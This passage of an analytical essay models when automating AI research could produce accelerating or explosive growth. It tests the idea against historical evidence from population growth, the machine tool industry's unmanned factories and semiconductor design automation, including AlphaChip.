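| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 40 |
| 2000 | 6.4 billion | – |

The doublings became faster for about 2,000 years, as expected if r was above 1. Ord cites a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that over the past million years population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. The early numbers are estimates, and other things changed over that time. Still, this is the best evidence that a loop can accelerate for a long time when it produces all of its own labour. The acceleration stopped in the second half of the twentieth century, when richer societies began having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. AI companies can turn extra income into more automated researchers by buying chips, as long as chips are available.

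### Partial automation

AI does not have to do all the research for the loop to accelerate. Suppose that effort combines human work H with AI work, and that AI's automated share is a:

E = H^(1−a) · (c · A)^a

If the amount of human work is constant, doubling A now multiplies effort by 2^a instead of 2. The condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to

a · r > 1

With an r of 2, progress accelerates once AI does more than half of the work. With an r of 1.25, AI has to do more than 80 percent. If r is below 1, progress does not accelerate even if AI does all of the work.

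Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into more steps, because better algorithms raise research effort indirectly, by making AI more capable. Each step has an elasticity, and multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the path. If 1 percent better algorithms make AI 0.5 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability adds 0.8 percent to research effort, then 1 percent better algorithms add 0.4 percent to research effort. Multiplying 0.4 by an r of 2 gives the whole loop a strength of 0.8, which is too weak to sustain acceleration.

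A weak step lowers the calculated strength of the whole loop. Suppose AI becomes excellent at a kind of coding that contributes little to new algorithms. Benchmark scores would rise, but the second elasticity would be close to zero, and so would the strength of the loop.

### Several technologies at once

AI research also depends on chips, and chip research depends on AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. In the model, growth is faster than exponential if each sector's automated share, divided by its β, adds up to more than 1 across all sectors.

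A simplified version shows why the terms add. The amount of AI labour available is the efficiency of the software, times the performance of a chip, times the number of chips. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so

growth of AI labour = software growth + chip performance growth + growth in the number of chips

If AI labour grows at rate G and the number of human researchers is constant, effort in any research sector with automated share f grows at f · G. With diminishing returns β, and λ set to 1 for simplicity, steady progress requires effort to grow β times as fast as the technology, so the technology grows at (f/β) · G. Software and chip performance each contribute a term of this form.

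The number of chips depends on the economy. Higher output pays for more chips, and those chips help to produce more output. Assume that spending on chips rises in proportion to output. Output then grows for two reasons. Research in the rest of the economy raises productivity, which adds another f/β. And AI does a share α of the work of producing goods and services, so output rises by α percent when AI labour rises by 1 percent. There is no β under α, because buying the millionth chip takes no new discovery. Adding everything up gives the condition

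f/β (software) + f/β (chips) + f/β (other research) + α > 1

The left side is the percentage by which AI labour eventually rises again after an initial rise of 1 percent. If it is 0.8, each round of gains is smaller than the last and the effect dies out, but if it is 1.1, each round is larger.

In this example the values of β for chips and other research come from Bloom and colleagues, and the rest of the numbers are assumptions:

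| Source of growth | Automated share | β | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software research | 100% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Chip research | 5% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 5% | 3 | 0.02 |
| Production of goods and services | 5% | – | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.12 |

Software research alone would slow down here even if fully automated, because its r is only 0.8. Small amounts of automation elsewhere raise the total above 1. Most of that increase comes from chip research, where the low β gives each automated hour a large effect. If AI did only 60 percent of the software research, the total would fall to 0.80 and growth would not run away.

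The formula also covers the self-building factory. If machines do all the work of production, α is 1 and the economy is exactly at the threshold even without any discoveries. Any lasting improvement from automated research then moves the economy past the threshold, just as any lasting learning did for the factory.

The economic loop is probably slower than the software loop, because building chip factories and power stations takes longer than changing code. But it does not have to involve the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single AI company can use revenue from better models to buy more chips, and that companies already do this.

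Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in the other sectors, their model reaches infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Markus' Academy, a webinar series at Princeton, summarises a model by Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti in which explosive growth is possible but arrives 75 years late, because slowly improving human tasks hold everything else back. Much of the gap between six years and 75 may come from different assumptions about how long people keep doing essential parts of the work. Adding up fixed automated shares can't settle how long that will be, because human work's share of costs may rise as everything else gets cheaper, as the fixed inputs' share did in the factory.

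### Shared and temporary acceleration

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold from the mathematics of stability. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. In the simplest case, the ratio is r times the fraction of each gain that survives testing and other obstacles to reach the next system. Extra money or researchers speed up progress without changing the ratio, so fast progress is not evidence that an industry has crossed the threshold. Growth just above the threshold can also be too slow to notice.

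Burtsev then considers several research organisations that learn from one another. Suppose two AI companies each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither company could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a ratio of 1.1. The same could be true of a machine tool maker and a steelworks, if the toolmaker depends on better steel from the steelworks and the steelworks uses the toolmaker's machines. Measuring each firm's loop separately would then underestimate the feedback in the whole system.

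A technology may cross the threshold only temporarily. In Burtsev's model, progress within one research approach gets harder without limit as the approach nears its full potential, so the ratio eventually falls below 1 again unless a breakthrough opens up a new approach. Forethought also expects r to drop below 1 near physical limits, which makes any period of acceleration the early part of an S-shaped curve. An industry could therefore have been above the threshold for ten or twenty years and then fallen back, and this might not be visible in its average growth over a century.

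## Machine tools: machines that make machines

*The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective* (Carlsson, 1983) defines machine tools as power-driven machines that cut, form or shape metal. A lathe turns a piece of metal against a cutting edge to make round parts such as shafts and screws. A milling machine feeds metal past a rotating cutter to make flat faces, slots and gears. Both machines contain many such parts and surfaces, so a workshop with a few machine tools can cut most of the precise parts for another set. People still have to cast the iron frames, fit the parts together and supply the power.

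The feedback loop extended beyond the workshop from the start. Carlsson thinks James Watt's steam engine of 1775 would probably have failed without John Wilkinson's new boring machine, which could cut a cylinder that was round enough. Steam engines then gave ironworks more power, and the extra iron went into more engines and machine tools.

### How a tool can make a more accurate tool

A lathe guides its cutter with a long screw, and any error in that screw reappears in the screws the lathe cuts. Copying alone would make each generation of machines slightly less accurate than the last, but machinists can improve accuracy by comparing surfaces with one another.

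Suppose a machinist has three roughly flat iron plates. The machinist coats one with dye, rubs it against another and scrapes away the high spots that the dye marks. Two plates that fit perfectly may still be curved, because one can bulge where the other is hollow. A third plate rules this out. Let a, b and c be the heights of the three surfaces above a true plane at matching points. Two plates fit only if their heights cancel, so fitting every pair requires

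a + b = 0, b + c = 0, c + a = 0

The first two equations give a = c, and the third then gives a = 0, so all three plates are flat. Turning the plates between fittings rules out a twisted shape that could otherwise remain. No tool used in the process has to be as flat as the finished plates.

Machinists can then use a plate to check the guideways of a new machine, and a machine with straighter guideways cuts straighter parts for later machines. This loop spreads accuracy to many machines at low cost, but in this case the increase in accuracy comes from a skilled person with a scraper.

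### From guns to cars

Many advances in machine tools came from solving a problem for one customer and then selling the solution to others. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) traces several examples. Thomas Blanchard's lathe for gunstocks also shaped the wooden forms on which shoemakers build shoes. Forging with dies, which the Colt revolver factory had improved, reached sewing machine makers by 1856. Bicycles needed ball bearings with hard, precisely round balls, which only grinding machines could finish. Turret lathes developed to shape bicycle hubs later made crankpins for locomotives.

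Industries with unrelated products need the same cutting operations, which Rosenberg called technological convergence. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, emphasises the knowledge that toolmakers built up as a result. They could use what they learned from gunmakers to help a bicycle factory that had never dealt with a gunmaker.

The sales records of Brown & Sharpe, a leading maker of light machine tools in Rhode Island, show one customer industry following another. McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, sorted the machines by buyer:

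| Buyer's industry | 1870–74 | 1880–84 | 1890–94 | 1895–99 | 1900–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing and shoe machines | 135 | 120 | 93 | 140 | 253 |
| Bicycles | 0 | 0 | 32 | 267 | 78 |
| Cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 268 |
| Machine tools | 16 | 63 | 194 | 439 | 649 |

Sales to other machine tool makers give a rough measure of the feedback loop. From 1861 to 1904, other toolmakers bought about 11 percent of the Brown & Sharpe machines whose buyers McDougall could identify by industry. At Bullard, which made heavier machines in Connecticut, the share was about 13 percent. These shares leave out machines that the companies kept for their own use, and some of the buyers may have been acting as agents. Even so, most machine tools were used to make other things. Toolmakers depended on customer demand, while the owner of a self-building factory can choose to devote more machine time to making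 new machines.

Brown & Sharpe's output accelerated. The company took until 1875 to ship its first 1,000 machine tools, and it shipped more than 12,000 between January 1899 and June 1905. McDougall attributes the growth to new industries with complicated products. Better tools inside the factory are a less likely cause, because the company used its own machines in production and its range showed no marked technical change.

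### Learning to build one model

In the 1950s the economist Werner Hirsch fitted experience curves to records from a large American manufacturer that had made machine tools for about 75 years. His "progress functions" track direct labour within a single factory, so they measure how quickly a plant learns to build one design. They can't show how much improved tools reduce the cost of later designs, the effect that matters most for the feedback loop.

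The consultancy Strategos puts the learning rate for new machine tool models at 15 to 25 percent. Its list combines figures from various sources and is only a rough guide, but it suggests that automation slows learning. Unlike a fitter, a lathe running at a fixed speed does not get faster with practice. For manual assembly combined with machining, the learning rate is 20 percent when machining makes up a quarter of the work and 10 percent when it makes up three-quarters.

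Short production runs limit learning further. A company that sells only 50 of a model gets fewer than six doublings, and its next model starts a new curve.

### Productivity and prices

Output per hour of labour in the machine tool industry grew unusually slowly for most of the period with good records. It should have grown unusually fast if the loop had made machine tools ever easier to build. Duke and Brand (1981) studied the American industry from 1958 to 1980 for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Cyclical behavior of productivity in the machine tool industry*. The bureau's later figures are in *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing*, and its *Machinery* series covers all machinery makers for comparison.

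| Period | Machine tools, growth per year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–80 | 1.1% | 2.8% (all manufacturing) |
| 1987–2000 | 0.2% | 2.4% (all machinery) |
| 2000–2017 | 2.1% | 1.1% (all machinery) |

Productivity in 2001 was the same as in 1987. It rose by 59 percent between 2002 and 2012, but by only another 6 percent in the next 11 years. Someone in 2012 might have mistaken the earlier rise for the start of a lasting acceleration. From 1987 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year, barely faster than in 1958–80, although the industry's factories had become far more automated.

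These figures cover only the United States, where foreign toolmakers were gaining market share. Imports made up well under 10 percent of American machine tool purchases before 1973 and 21 percent in 1978, so the figures may leave out faster progress in Japan.

No reliable, quality-adjusted price series covers the industry's whole history. Prices per machine are a poor substitute because the machines changed so much. Carlsson reports that average power rose from 11.9 horsepower in 1938 to 50 in 1958. Without such a series, nobody can fit Wright's law to machine tools in general. Official statistics may also understate productivity growth if they miss improvements in quality, but this would hide an acceleration only if the understatement increased over time.

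### Numerical control and the unmanned plants

For more than a century, the main advances in machine tools helped mass producers most. As the car industry grew, for example, E. P. Bullard invented a machine that cut the time to make a flywheel from 18 minutes to about one. Toolmakers built complicated products in small batches, so they could seldom use these advances themselves.

Numerical control was better suited to them. It guides a machine tool by coded instructions, originally punched on tape, so switching to a different part mostly means changing the instructions. Carlsson traces it to 1948, when the engineer John Parsons began working on how to mill aircraft wings from solid aluminium. Transistors and integrated circuits later reduced the number of control components by up to 90 percent. Much of the progress therefore depended on electronics from outside the industry.

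Toolmakers sold better machines to others much faster than they replaced their own. They began using numerical control in their own factories in the mid-1950s, but adoption was slow. By 1976–78 just under 4 percent of the American industry's machine tools had it, compared with 2 percent across all metalworking. Duke and Brand also found that 40 percent of the industry's machine tools were more than 20 years old. In 1977 makers of metal-cutting tools spent about half as much per employee on plant and equipment as the average manufacturer.

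In November 1981 Duke and Brand concluded that toolmakers could build unmanned factories for other industries but could not afford the downtime of such complex systems themselves. The Japanese toolmaker Yamazaki had opened one the month before. Mazak's *Company History* (the company now uses the name of its machines) gives October 1981 as the start of unmanned night work at its Oguchi plant. Bessant (1985), in *Flexible Manufacturing Systems*, compares the plant's two automated lines with conventional machining:

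| | Conventional machining | Oguchi |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 215 | 12 |
| Machine tools | 68 | 18 |
| Unfinished parts in the plant | 2,760 | 120 |
| Time for a part to pass through | 35–90 days | 2–3 days |
| Floor space | 6,500 m² | 2,790 m² |

The system cost about £10 million and paid for itself in two years. A company executive told Hazelhurst, in *Japan builds factory with no workers*, that six people worked each of two shifts, and that the machines kept running for eight hours after the second shift went home at midnight.

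People still did essential work. At Oguchi, four operators loaded parts onto pallets by hand, and one of the two lines needed manual tool changes. The night shift relied on pallets that people had loaded in advance. The Los Angeles Times' *Employees Exit but Work Goes On* describes a similar plant in Kentucky in 1985, where a machine that could not correct a fault shut down for the night and the company kept people for intricate jobs.

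The table covers only the machining of parts, and producing a finished machine tool involves much more. The time to produce a machine tool fell from four months to one month. If the stages run one after another, machining takes two or three days of that month, so even instant machining would shorten it by at most a tenth.

Yamazaki's next plant, at Minokamo, automated more of the work. Kemelhor, in *Manufacturing Automation in Japan*, describes a visit in February 1986. About 300 people, including 60 engineers, worked there with 60 machine tools and 30 robots. They produced 250 machine tools a month and had cut delivery times from about 90 days to 14. The plant ran unmanned during the third shift and on Sundays. Much of the software and many of the computers came from IBM.

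Later plants ran unattended for longer but still used human operators. Seisanzai Japan (2019) reports that DS3, a factory of the Japanese toolmaker Okuma, can run for up to 72 hours unattended. Operators still make the smallest batches during the day, while robots handle the medium-sized ones at night. Toolmakers also depend on specialised components from elsewhere. *Manufacturing in California* (2012), a presentation from a machine tool plant in Davis, lists spindle units and servo motors among the key parts that came from Japan.

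### Why the loop did not run away

Sixty machine tools at the Minokamo plant helped to produce 250 more each month, so they matched their own number in about a week. The comparison is crude, because the plant also used outside components and some of its products were simpler than the machines that made them. But even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the stock of machine tools could have doubled several times a year if every new machine had been used to build more.

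Demand for machine tools was limited. Duke and Brand report that the number in use in the United States hardly changed between 1963 and 1976–78, although the industries using them generally produced more. Faster machines let customers increase output without buying more of them. Decades after Kemelhor's visit, a reorganisation at Minokamo that included artificial intelligence and driverless forklifts raised capacity to 350 machines a month, according to Imagelink Global. That is only 40 percent more than in 1986, though the machines have also become more capable.

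Demand was unstable as well as limited. American production fell from 50,000 machine tools in 1929 to 5,500 in 1932. Swings in new orders often exceed the industry's average sales (Kallenberg and Fine, 1996, *Analysis and Business Cycles in the U.S. Machine Tool Industry*). Between 1966 and 1971, output fell by 48 percent but hours worked fell by only 34 percent, so productivity dropped by 21 percent. Hours fell less partly because companies kept skilled workers they would need later. Recessions also discouraged investment in better equipment. But recessions cannot fully explain the low productivity, because it was still below its 1966 level at the next two peaks, in 1974 and 1979.

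The small automated share explains more. From 1958 to 1977, wages and salaries made up 58 percent of value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases) at makers of metal-cutting tools, compared with 47 percent in manufacturing as a whole. The other 42 percent covers the contribution of machine tools, along with buildings, other equipment and profit. Even if machine tools supplied all of that 42 percent and became free, the cost of labor would limit the loop's growth rate to about 1.7 times its starting value.

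Small batches were one reason for the low share, because they ruled out the cheapest forms of automation until numerical control arrived. They also meant that parts spent most of their time waiting. Bessant cites a British estimate that a part took about 30 times as long to pass through a factory as it took to machine. At that ratio, infinitely fast machine tools would shorten a part's time in the factory by about 3 percent.

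This is why huge technical gains could have so little effect on the industry's own productivity. Cutting speeds rose from at most 25 feet per minute before 1900 to 150 with tungsten carbide and several thousand with diamond-tipped tools. These speeds show little sign that improvements were running out. Each improvement may still have required more research than the last, but we cannot calculate β without records of research effort.

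The evidence that precision reached a useful limit is also weak. Customers kept finding uses for more accurate machines, as the bicycle makers had with their ball bearings. Greater precision does get harder to achieve, however. A metre of steel lengthens by about 12 thousandths of a millimetre for each degree of warming, and Today's Medical Developments reports that Mazak's Inabe plant keeps its production floor within 1°C of the target temperature.

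The best-supported explanation is therefore that only a small share of production was automated and demand was limited. Automation at Yamazaki removed much of the labour in machining, but assembly, outside components and engineering remained, and customers did not need the number of machine tools to double every few months.

People also still did most of the inventing in this loop. By 1981 computer graphics had made designers about four times as productive, according to industry representatives who spoke to Duke and Brand, but people still decided what to design. In the wider American metalworking machinery industry, the professional and technical workforce grew by 14 percent from 1970, compared with 5 percent in manufacturing as a whole, as companies looked for programmers and electronics technicians to run the new machines.

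## Semiconductors: computers that help design computers

In the machine tool industry, people did nearly all of the inventing. In the semiconductor industry, computers have done part of it for decades.

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds transistors, which are electrical switches. Groups of transistors form gates, which carry out simple logical operations. Chips improve when manufacturing research makes transistors smaller and when designers find better ways to connect them. Computers help with both, and faster chips make those computers more useful.

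### Learning to make memory chips

Memory chips are well suited to measuring learning in production because competing companies sell nearly identical products. Irwin and Klenow studied DRAM, the main working memory of most computers, in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), using quarterly data from 32 companies between 1974 and 1992. The data cover seven generations of chips, from 4K (about 4,000 bits of storage) to 16M (about 16 million). Cost figures for individual companies weren't available, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from market prices and each company's share of sales.

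The learning rate averaged 20 percent and ranged from 10 to 27 percent. The figure usually cited at the time was 28 percent, which Irwin and Klenow traced to a 1974 magazine article and a government study of average prices from 1964 to 1975.

Most of this learning raises the yield, the percentage of finished chips that work. Early in a generation, as many as 90 percent of chips may be faulty, but later fewer than 10 percent are. Raising the yield from 10 percent to 90 percent cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth, if the cost of processing stays the same. Raising it from 90 percent to 100 percent would cut the cost by only another 10 percent. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, also finds that learning is strongest early in a product's life.

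Little of the learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found carryover in only two of the seven generations, and it was weak in both. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* suggests one reason: some knowledge applies only to the production line where engineers gained it. It also attributes rising yields to deliberate work on the process, not simply to the number of chips produced.

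Companies also learned from one another. A company learned about three times as much from each extra chip it made as from each extra chip a competitor made. But its competitors together had usually made more than three times as many chips as it had, so in total it learned at least as much from their production as from its own.

Learning within a generation explains only part of why computing became so cheap. The experience curve for transistors, which spans many generations, implies a learning rate of about 44 percent. Within a single generation, the typical memory chip had a learning rate less than half as high. Much of the difference comes from fitting more transistors on each new generation of chips, which takes research.

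### The research behind Moore's law

Bloom and colleagues measured semiconductor research by dividing the combined R&D spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the average wage of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling every two years (35 percent a year with continuous compounding).

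The size of the increase depends on whose research is counted. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its figures mostly reflect the growth of a young company. In the table, β is the yearly decline in research productivity divided by 35 percent.

| Research included | Increase, 1971–2014 | β |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by each company's share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 0.14 |
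| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.19 |
| Broad measure, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 0.22 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 0.39 |

The usual estimate of β for semiconductors, 0.2, is the lowest in the study apart from one unusual estimate for cotton. For the whole economy, β is 3.1 in the published version. The semiconductor figure is lower even though research productivity fell faster there (6.8 percent a year, against 5.3 percent in the economy), because chips were also improving more than 20 times as fast. For each doubling of its technology, the chip industry needed 15 percent more research to keep up the pace, while the economy needed more than eight times as much research as before.

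Bloom and colleagues think demand explains why chip research grew so quickly. So many industries wanted better chips that companies could afford to keep hiring researchers. The industry's success therefore paid for more research, but much of that money went to additional people.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder". It argues that a chip is 32 million times as dense after 25 doublings, so it is not surprising if the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers. This is a fair point about the word, and it also explains why β is so low.

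### From hand-drawn layouts to AlphaChip

In the early 1970s, engineers drew chip layouts by hand, and technicians cut the patterns into plastic film. Software later took over much of the work of placing gates and routing the wires between them. Logic synthesis, which spread around 1990, automated an earlier step. An engineer writes code describing what the chip should do at each clock tick, and software translates it into gates.

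The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a series of forecasts by experts from the industry, includes estimates of what these changes achieved. ITRS's *Design* (2011) gives the number of gates that one designer could complete in a year:

| Year | Change | Gates per designer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 | – |
| 1993 | Design teams get automatic placement and routing | 5,550 | Software |
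| 1995 | One engineer takes a block from code to layout | 9,090 | Organisation |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 | Reuse |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 | Reuse |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from synthesis to layout | 91,000 | Software |
| 2003 | Integrated tools for checking designs | 125,000 | Software |
| 2005 | Design at a more abstract level | 200,000 | Software |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 600,000 | Reuse |
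| 2009 | Many identical processor cores | 1,200,000 | Reuse |

Productivity rose 300-fold, mostly through the reuse of existing designs rather than automation. Multiplying the gains of each type gives a factor of 37 for reuse, 5 for software and 1.6 for organisation. Reusing a block saves the labour of designing it again, and software helps to fit the blocks together, but copying an old design does not produce a new idea.

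AI has since taken on parts of layout that relied on human judgement. AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in 2021, learns by trial and error to place a chip's large memory blocks one at a time. Its training rewards layouts with short wires and little crowding. Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of the TPU, the chip it uses to train its AI models, so AI is helping to design the hardware for later AI.

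Engineers disagree about how much AlphaChip adds. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that older methods often did as well or better. Google's team replied that the comparison left out training the system needs.

Another Google system, the coding agent AlphaEvolve, works on an earlier stage of design. In 2025 it found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the simpler version for a future TPU. Engineers describe circuits in code, so the coding agents that AI companies were using in 2026 can work on this stage too.

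In 2011 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) expected that by 2025 specifications would be precise enough for software to design and check a chip from them, a much broader task than placing blocks or simplifying a circuit. It forecast that one designer would then complete 95 million gates a year, 79 times as many as in 2009.

### Design costs and the productivity gap

ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001) put the cost of designing a chip for a handheld organiser at about $15 million. Without the improvements made since 1993, it would have been $342 million. The 2011 edition gives $25.7 million for a more complex chip for portable devices, compared with about $7.7 billion without the improvements. The saving grew from a factor of 23 to a factor of 300.

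Without better design methods, companies would have made simpler chips rather than spend $7.7 billion designing such a chip, so the real benefit was much smaller than the calculated saving. The data are also limited. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports complaints at an industry conference that the roadmap's cost chart used figures from only one company and one design. A Japanese group estimated that designers in 1999 were already six times as productive as the roadmap assumed.

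Even with these improvements, design did not keep up with manufacturing. ITRS calls this the design productivity gap: the number of available transistors grows faster than designers' ability to use them. By the roadmap's figures, designer productivity grew by 31 percent a year from 1990 to 2011, while a transistor count that doubles every two years grows by 41 percent a year. Over 21 years, those rates give 300 times as much output per designer but about 1,450 times as many transistors. A team would have had to become nearly five times as large to use them all.

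New kinds of work also appeared as software took over old ones. By 2011, the teams that checked designs for errors were growing so quickly that the ITRS called verification a bottleneck that had reached "crisis proportions". Software for the chip added $14.1 million to the $25.7 million hardware bill. Labour was becoming a larger share of design costs because engineers' pay was rising faster than the price of their tools. Fixed inputs took up a growing share of the self-building factory's costs in the same way.

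### Has computing progress accelerated?

Over a long enough period, progress in information technology has sped up. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) analysed records of data storage, data transmission and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Doubling times became shorter in all six, and the researchers could statistically reject growth at a constant percentage rate.

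They could not tell what kind of acceleration it was. They tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, and two periods of ordinary exponential growth, the second faster than the first. All three fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed enormously. The two-period version fit slightly better on most of the series. If it is right, the growth rate jumped once and did not keep rising.

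The data have other limits. They include only record-setting machines, and the series for calculation speed runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to chips. A switch to a better technology can speed up progress without any feedback. Nordhaus, for example, found a break in the trend of computing speed around the Second World War, when governments were spending heavily on electronics.

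The timing also makes feedback an unlikely explanation for most of the acceleration. Mechanical calculators did little to help people invent better calculators, and computers began to design chips only near the end of the period. If feedback were the main cause, progress should have accelerated most after design automation spread. In Bloom and colleagues' data, transistor counts grew at a roughly constant rate from 1971 to 2014.

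Some measures have slowed down since then or even earlier. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, notes that the clock speed of processors stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Memory chips slowed in stages:

| Period | Growth in DRAM capacity | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 years up to 1998 | Fourfold every three years | 59% |
| From 1998 | Doubling every two years | 41% |
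| 2006–2010 | One doubling in four years | 19% |

Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially when Rieber wrote, partly because manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip. Growth in the other measures slowed while designers were becoming far more productive. Design software can arrange transistors better, but it can't remove the heat that limits clock speeds.

### Three forecasts of machine-driven progress

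The computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil all used equations to predict how computing would develop once machines helped to improve it. Ord notes that Moravec, in 1999 and 2003, modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law, as Solomonoff had in 1985. Solomonoff's date for infinite speed depends on when machines take over the research, whereas Moravec expected robots with human-level reasoning by about 2040.

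Kurzweil preferred a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If computing power doubled every two years today and the growth rate doubled every 20 years, computing power would be doubling every year in 20 years and every six months in 40 years, but it would never become infinite. Kurzweil's best-known date for the "singularity", when machine intelligence transforms human life, is 2045.

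None of these dates has arrived, but we can already compare their assumptions with the record. Kurzweil's curve is the easiest to check because it requires growth rates to rise before machines replace researchers, which the trends since the 1970s do not support. Rieber also points out that clock speeds fell far short of the projection in Kurzweil's 2005 book, a projection based on the 2002 industry roadmap.

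The 18-fold increase in research effort contradicts Solomonoff's assumption that ideas never get harder to find, but correcting it changes his forecast little. If the first doubling takes two years, raising β from zero to 0.2 delays infinite speed from four years to about 4.7. The forecast depends more on his assumptions that machines do all the research and that nothing else holds them back. The chip industry has never met these conditions, so its history cannot refute his forecast.

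### Testing the 20 percent threshold

A more recent model by Davidson and colleagues yields a more testable result, that automating 20 percent of hardware research would be enough for explosive growth even without automation anywhere else. The figure follows from a β of 0.2, because a partly automated loop accelerates once the automated share exceeds β.

Whether chip design passed 20 percent long ago depends on how one measures the automated share. The table uses the roadmap's figures:

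| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Labour saved on a 2011 chip compared with 1990 methods | 99.7% |
| The same, counting only gains from software | 80% |
| Tools as a share of the cost of an engineer plus tools, 1990 | 35% |
| The same, if design is half of all hardware research | 18% |

The last row is only an illustration, because the roadmap does not give design's share of hardware research. The roadmap reports that investment in manufacturing processes was much larger than investment in design technology, so design tools may have been an even smaller part of the whole.

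If the automated share had been 35 percent and β had been 0.2, the growth rate would have risen by 11 percent with each doubling, even without new researchers. After 20 doublings, transistor counts would have been doubling every three months instead of every two years. That didn't happen, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

The automated share is one candidate. In the model, it measures how much research effort increases when computers do more work. The first two rows of the table instead measure how much labour a fixed task no longer requires. A program that routes wires may do the work of a thousand people, but running it twice as fast does not double the amount of chip research.

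The cost share is closer to what the model requires, since companies presumably buy tools as long as they add as much per dollar as engineers do. But it is probably too high. Much of the price of design software pays for the programmers who write it, and faster chips don't increase the number of programmers. ITRS also notes that the optimisation problems are intractable, so software produces good solutions instead of the best ones. Extra computing power may then yield only slightly shorter wires. Design automation was therefore partial automation in the sense of Davidson and colleagues, and its effective share may well have been below 20 percent.

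β is the other candidate, and the problem here is more basic. The estimate of 0.2 treats all research effort as if it grew only as fast as spending divided by wages. If computers also contributed, effort really grew faster, because the computers themselves were improving by 35 percent a year. A higher β is then needed to explain why progress did not accelerate.

Let a be the automated share, h the growth of measured research effort and g the growth of chip performance. Treating measured effort as human work, total effort grows at (1 − a) · h + a · g. Steady progress requires this to equal β · g. Dividing by g gives

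β = a + (1 − a) · h/g

Measured effort grew by about 7 percent a year and transistor counts by 35 percent, so h/g is 0.2. The table shows the β that fits the record for different values of a.

| Automated share in the past | β |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 35% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.60 |

The threshold for acceleration is a share equal to β, and the past share is below it in every row. It must be, because growth was only steady even with a growing workforce, so the loop could not sustain progress on its own. The history of chips is therefore consistent with the model's condition, but it shows that 20 percent is the right threshold only if computers contributed almost nothing to chip research in the past.

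The same calculation also gives some support to the idea of a runaway. Computers' past share of research effort is never more than 20 percentage points below the threshold. If they already supplied 35 percent of the effort, raising their share to a little over 48 percent would be enough to reach it. AI that replaced a modest fraction of the remaining human work could therefore have a large effect, even though decades of design automation did not.

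That conclusion depends on the automated share staying high as computing gets cheaper. The roadmap's finding that labour made up a growing share of design costs suggests otherwise. If each improvement in the tools makes the remaining human work more important, the effective share falls unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. The calculation also measures performance by the number of transistors. ITRS quotes a wry industry "law" that transistor counts grow exponentially while usefulness grows only linearly. If the benefit to research grows more slowly than transistor counts, the loop is weaker than the calculation implies.

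### The cost of fabrication plants

Even a perfect chip design needs a plant that can make it. In a 2011 study, Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's 2004 remark that the cost of a semiconductor plant was doubling every three years, a trend the industry calls "Moore's Second Law".

At that rate, the cost of a plant rises 16-fold in 12 years, while the number of transistors on a chip rises 64-fold. Transistors can therefore still get cheaper, but a company has to raise far more money before it can make any. If its sales grow by 10 percent a year, the cost of a new plant relative to those sales doubles about every five years. Plant costs have risen more slowly since 2004, but a leading plant still cost roughly $20 billion by the mid-2020s, which few companies can afford.

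An expensive plant also loses money if it doesn't have enough new designs to make, so the 2001 roadmap describes "fill the fab" as a rallying cry for design technology. Design automation helps supply those designs, but it doesn't make the plant cheaper. Manufacturers have tried to lower costs by using larger silicon wafers, the discs on which they make many chips at once. Rieber mentions that work on 450 mm wafers stopped even though Intel, TSMC and Samsung had all invested in it.

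Physical production can fail in ways that research cannot quickly fix. The cost of hard drive storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat.

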